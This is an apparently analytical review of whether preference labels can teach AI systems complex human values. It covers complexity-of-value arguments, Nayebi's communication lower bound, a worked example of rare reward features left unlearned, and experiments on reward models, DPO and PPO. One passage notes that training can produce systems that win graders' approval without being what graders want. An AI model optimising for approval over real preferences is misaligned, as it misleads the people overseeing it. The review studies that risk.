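Part of this dispute is about what "complex" means. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky defines the idea for an AI that must contain everything it needs when its makers finish it and can't observe humans afterward. Such an AI's preferences would need to contain a large amount of data. This claim is about describing values from scratch, so a pretrained model could still need only a short pointer to values it already represents.

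*But exactly how complex and fragile*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that the difficulty of writing values down is good evidence that they are hard to learn. It compares describing a face by hand with having a machine-learning system learn faces from examples. The post accepts that neither method would produce exactly human values, but questions whether a small error would lose everything of value.

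*Underestimating complexity of value because goodness feels like a simple property* argues that the boundary between good and bad happiness is far more irregular than it feels, and that an AI would need far more examples to learn it than people expect. People expect a few examples to be enough because the difference feels as simple as the one between red and blue. It may feel that way because the brain does complicated work and we experience the result as a single quantity.

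Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose defend the optimistic view in their essay "AI is easy to control". They argue that instilling human values in an AI will be easy and put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, according to Steven Byrnes's reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Byrnes is much more pessimistic.

*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects that nobody disputed that an AI could figure out what humans want. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* adds that training produces systems whose outputs make graders click "thumbs up", which aren't necessarily the systems graders would prefer. Both objections matter for the pretraining explanation, because a model's ability to describe human values accurately doesn't show that a few thousand comparisons made it act on them.

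### A lower bound on agreement

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, gives a mathematical argument for pessimism. N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree on M tasks. Each task has a function that assigns a value to every possible state of the world. The agents exchange messages until any two of them have estimates within ε of each other, with probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi's theorem states that, in the worst case, they must exchange a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

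M × N² × log(1/ε).

If each value counts as a task, alignment takes more resources as the number of values and the number of people overseeing the AI grow.

The proof gives each agent a secret whole number for every task, drawn uniformly from 2ⁿ possibilities. The value to estimate is the sum of the secrets, divided by 2ⁿ⁺¹. If one agent sends another only t bits about its secret, the messages can distinguish at most 2ᵗ groups of possible secrets. When the groups are too large, the second agent's estimate will usually be more than ε away. Nayebi calculates that any two agents need at least

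t ≥ log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε))

bits per task, which is 5.6 bits for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Fifty thousand comparisons carry at most 10,000 to 23,000 bits, enough for roughly 2,000 to 4,000 such tasks with one person and one AI.

The growth with N² is less convincing than the growth with M. Nayebi adds up the bits for every pair of agents, which assumes that no message can help two pairs at once. But in this construction, one agent could collect all the secrets and send everyone the total, which takes only 2(N − 1) messages per task. People also don't have to agree with each other for an AI to agree with each of them.

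The growth with M depends on the secrets being independent and uniform. Learning about one task therefore reveals nothing about the next, and nobody can guess a secret in advance. These assumptions exclude cases where a few dimensions underlie all the tasks or where pretraining has already revealed most of the secrets. The theorem shows that alignment requires a lot of information if values are numerous, unrelated and unknown beforehand, but it does not establish whether human values are like that.

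### Twenty thousand rare features

A dataset can leave most of a complex reward unlearned even if every annotator is attentive and the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose, as in the earlier prior, that the weights are independent with a variance of 1 and the gaps have a variance of 4. Suppose also that 20 common features account for 95% of the variance in the gaps, and 20,000 rare features account for the other 5%, or 0.2.

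For each rare feature, the average squared difference between the two responses is then 0.2/20,000, or 0.00001. The feature might differ by 1 unit in one pair out of 100,000 and not at all in the others. An example is whether an answer about houseplants warns that lilies are poisonous to cats. In a dataset of 50,000 pairs, about 60% of such features would never appear.

Since p(1 − p) is at most ¼, the Fisher information that 50,000 labels carry about each rare weight is at most

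50,000 × ¼ × 0.00001 = 0.125.

The van Trees inequality, a Bayesian version of the limit on estimation error, adds the information in the prior, which is 1 here, to the 0.125 from the labels. The average squared error of any estimate is therefore at least 1/(1 + 0.125), or 0.89. The rare weights started with a variance of 1, so at least 89% of that variance remains. Halving the original variance would take at least 400,000 labels.

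The labels carry roughly 1,000 bits in total about the rare weights and about 100 bits about the common ones. But that is only about 0.05 bits per rare weight, compared with about 5 bits per common weight.

Ordinary tests would hardly reveal the problem. Someone who knew only the 20 common weights could predict about 77% of new labels, compared with about 78% for someone who knew every weight. The rare features seldom change which of two responses scores higher, and when they do, the gap is usually small and the label is close to a coin flip. On a test of 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the accuracy is 1.3 points, which is larger than the difference between 77% and 78%.

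The learning curve would also have an elbow. An ideal learner would reach roughly 73% after 150 labels, 76% after 1,500 and 77% after 50,000. A researcher looking at this curve might conclude that the reward has about 20 features, although it has 20,020.

None of this shows that human values have this form. The number of features and the 95–5 split are invented, and some of the rare features could be trivial tastes. The example also assumes that the rare weights are unrelated. If a pretrained model already represents warnings about lilies, grapes and chocolate as concern for people's pets, a label about one would provide information about the others. With enough connections like this, 20,000 features could require only about as many labels as a few dozen unrelated ones.

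### Tests that would separate the explanations

| Test | Values have few dimensions | The pretrained model already represents them | The labels carried little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a reward of known complexity | Human labels are as easy to learn as a simple planted reward | A familiar reward needs far fewer labels than an arbitrary one of equal complexity | A complex planted reward passes ordinary tests but fails on its rare features |
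| Better labels, same number | Little change | Little change | Clear gains on whatever the earlier annotators missed |
| Same labels, weaker pretrained model | Little change, if the model represents the few features | Much worse results | Different models fill the gaps differently |
| Held-out value conflicts | Good results | Good results with a strong model | Results near chance, or whatever the pretrained model already favoured |

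The explanations' predictions overlap, so no single test is decisive. Testing on held-out conflicts can't distinguish simple values from values the model already knew unless one also varies the pretrained model.

### The same labels on different pretrained models

Several experiments come close to one of these tests. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same comparisons with the same settings. They recorded how each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to one-word questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

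An earlier analysis of 10 leading public reward models found that those built on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The same difference exists in the probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models assign to these words, before any training on human feedback.

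In the controlled experiment, about 77,000 comparisons narrowed the gap between reward models built on the two model families but didn't close it. The rankings stopped changing about a third of the way through training. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce the gap. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons.

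If human values were simple and the labels measured them well, the models should have converged much sooner. The preference for one group of words over another is a single dimension, and 100,000 comparisons can carry as much as 20,000 to 46,000 bits. So either few of the comparisons were relevant to this dimension, or training failed to extract the information they contained. Pretraining evidently determined what the comparisons did not, but differently in the two model families. The resulting preferences can't both accurately reflect what people value, although both kinds of reward model rank among the best on RewardBench.

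The evidence is limited in two ways. First, a preference for "freedom" over "love" in one-word answers may have little effect on full responses, although Christian and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer answers showed similar patterns. Second, the experiment compares different model families rather than weaker and stronger models. Wang and colleagues varied model size, but even their largest model didn't predict preferences better with more comparisons.

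*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models pretrained with extra text portraying AI positively behaved better after post-training than models that relied on post-training alone. Adding the text only during the last 10% of pretraining brought most of the benefit. This supports the view that post-training builds on what pretraining supplied, though the result concerns how AI systems behave, not human values as a whole.

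### Labels about something else

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the comparisons contained any information about values. The study asked models at different stages of training 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Training on example conversations quickly changed the models' positions. Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then usually changed them little. The chosen and rejected responses in these datasets took nearly the same positions and differed mostly in wording, tone and length. On climate change, however, one method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 27 percentage points.

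*Dataset Featurization* (2025) reports a similar result for HH-RLHF. In a linear model with 50 features, the two that counted most in favour of a response were educational content and a structure with clear, distinct sections.

Bhatia and colleagues then built a dataset in which the two responses did differ in values. For each of 9,453 prompts, a language model wrote one response that supported a position and one that opposed it, and the labels always favoured the same side. They tried three training methods. When the labels favoured support for immigration, the probability of a supportive answer from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model changed as follows:

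| Method | Change in support |
|---|---|
| DPO | +53 points |
| SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't refer back to the starting model | +15 points |
| PPO, reinforcement learning with a separate reward model | 0 points |

When the labels favoured opposition instead, DPO moved the model only part of the way.

The DPO result is good evidence that the standard datasets left these positions unchanged because their comparisons were about other things. Fewer than 10,000 prompts were enough to change the positions once the paired responses differed on them. But a model can also stay nearly unchanged when the labels are informative. PPO barely changed the model with the same comparisons, probably because of the penalty for departing from the starting model. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

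The responses changed along with the labels, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of better labels with the number of labels held fixed. A cleaner test would be to have careful experts relabel an existing dataset, then train one reward model on the old labels and another on the new ones. Shen, Sharma and Qin did the reverse by flipping 30% of the labels, and accuracy on ordinary tests fell only modestly. Improving the labels might therefore also make little difference on such tests, even if it taught the model a good deal about rare features.

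### Planted opinions and unfamiliar questions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) instilled the opinions of real groups of people in language models. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagreed, such as 200 questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. They split each set of questions in two and wrote 25 rewordings of every question in one half. They trained three pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on answers from the two groups, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%.

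On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the majority. On the other half of the questions, for which they had seen no answers, they also shifted towards the group that supplied more of the training answers. This shift was smaller and happened mostly as the group's share rose from 30% to 70%, then levelled off.

A model can generalise like this only if it has already learned something about which opinions go together, so the result supports the pretraining explanation. But that explanation has limits, because even when every training answer came from one group, the model's answers to the other questions didn't fully match the group's. The model seems to have learned a general leaning, and learning the group's remaining opinions would require labels for them.

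Liu and colleagues also tested whether further training could remove a preference. A second round of training on a roughly balanced mixture of example answers removed it, but DPO with a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started.

Many evenly split labels are precise evidence that people are divided, but training on them with DPO leaves the model with whatever preference it already had. DPO defines the reward gap between two answers as β times the change in the model's log-odds between them, where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. An even split implies a gap of 0, so the best fit is no change. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of one answer and β is 0.1. Bringing the odds to 1 to 1 requires a gap of 0.1 × ln 99, or 0.46, in favour of the other answer, so about 61% of the labels must favour that answer.

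Other experiments have used simpler simulated rewards. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) simulated a user whose preferences depended entirely on a helpfulness score and gave each model 10 examples to adapt. This reward is known to be simple, so the experiment can't show what a small dataset leaves out of a complex reward. Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model as the ground truth, but its complexity is unknown.

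A more informative experiment would generate 50,000 training labels from a known reward like the 20,020-feature one, then test the learner on pairs in which the common features are tied and one rare feature differs by 1 unit. Someone who knew the weights could predict about 67% of those test labels, while a learner without help from pretraining would manage about 55% at best. A test with 400 labels could easily detect that difference. The same test is harder to run on human values because somebody first has to think of the features that the training data lack.
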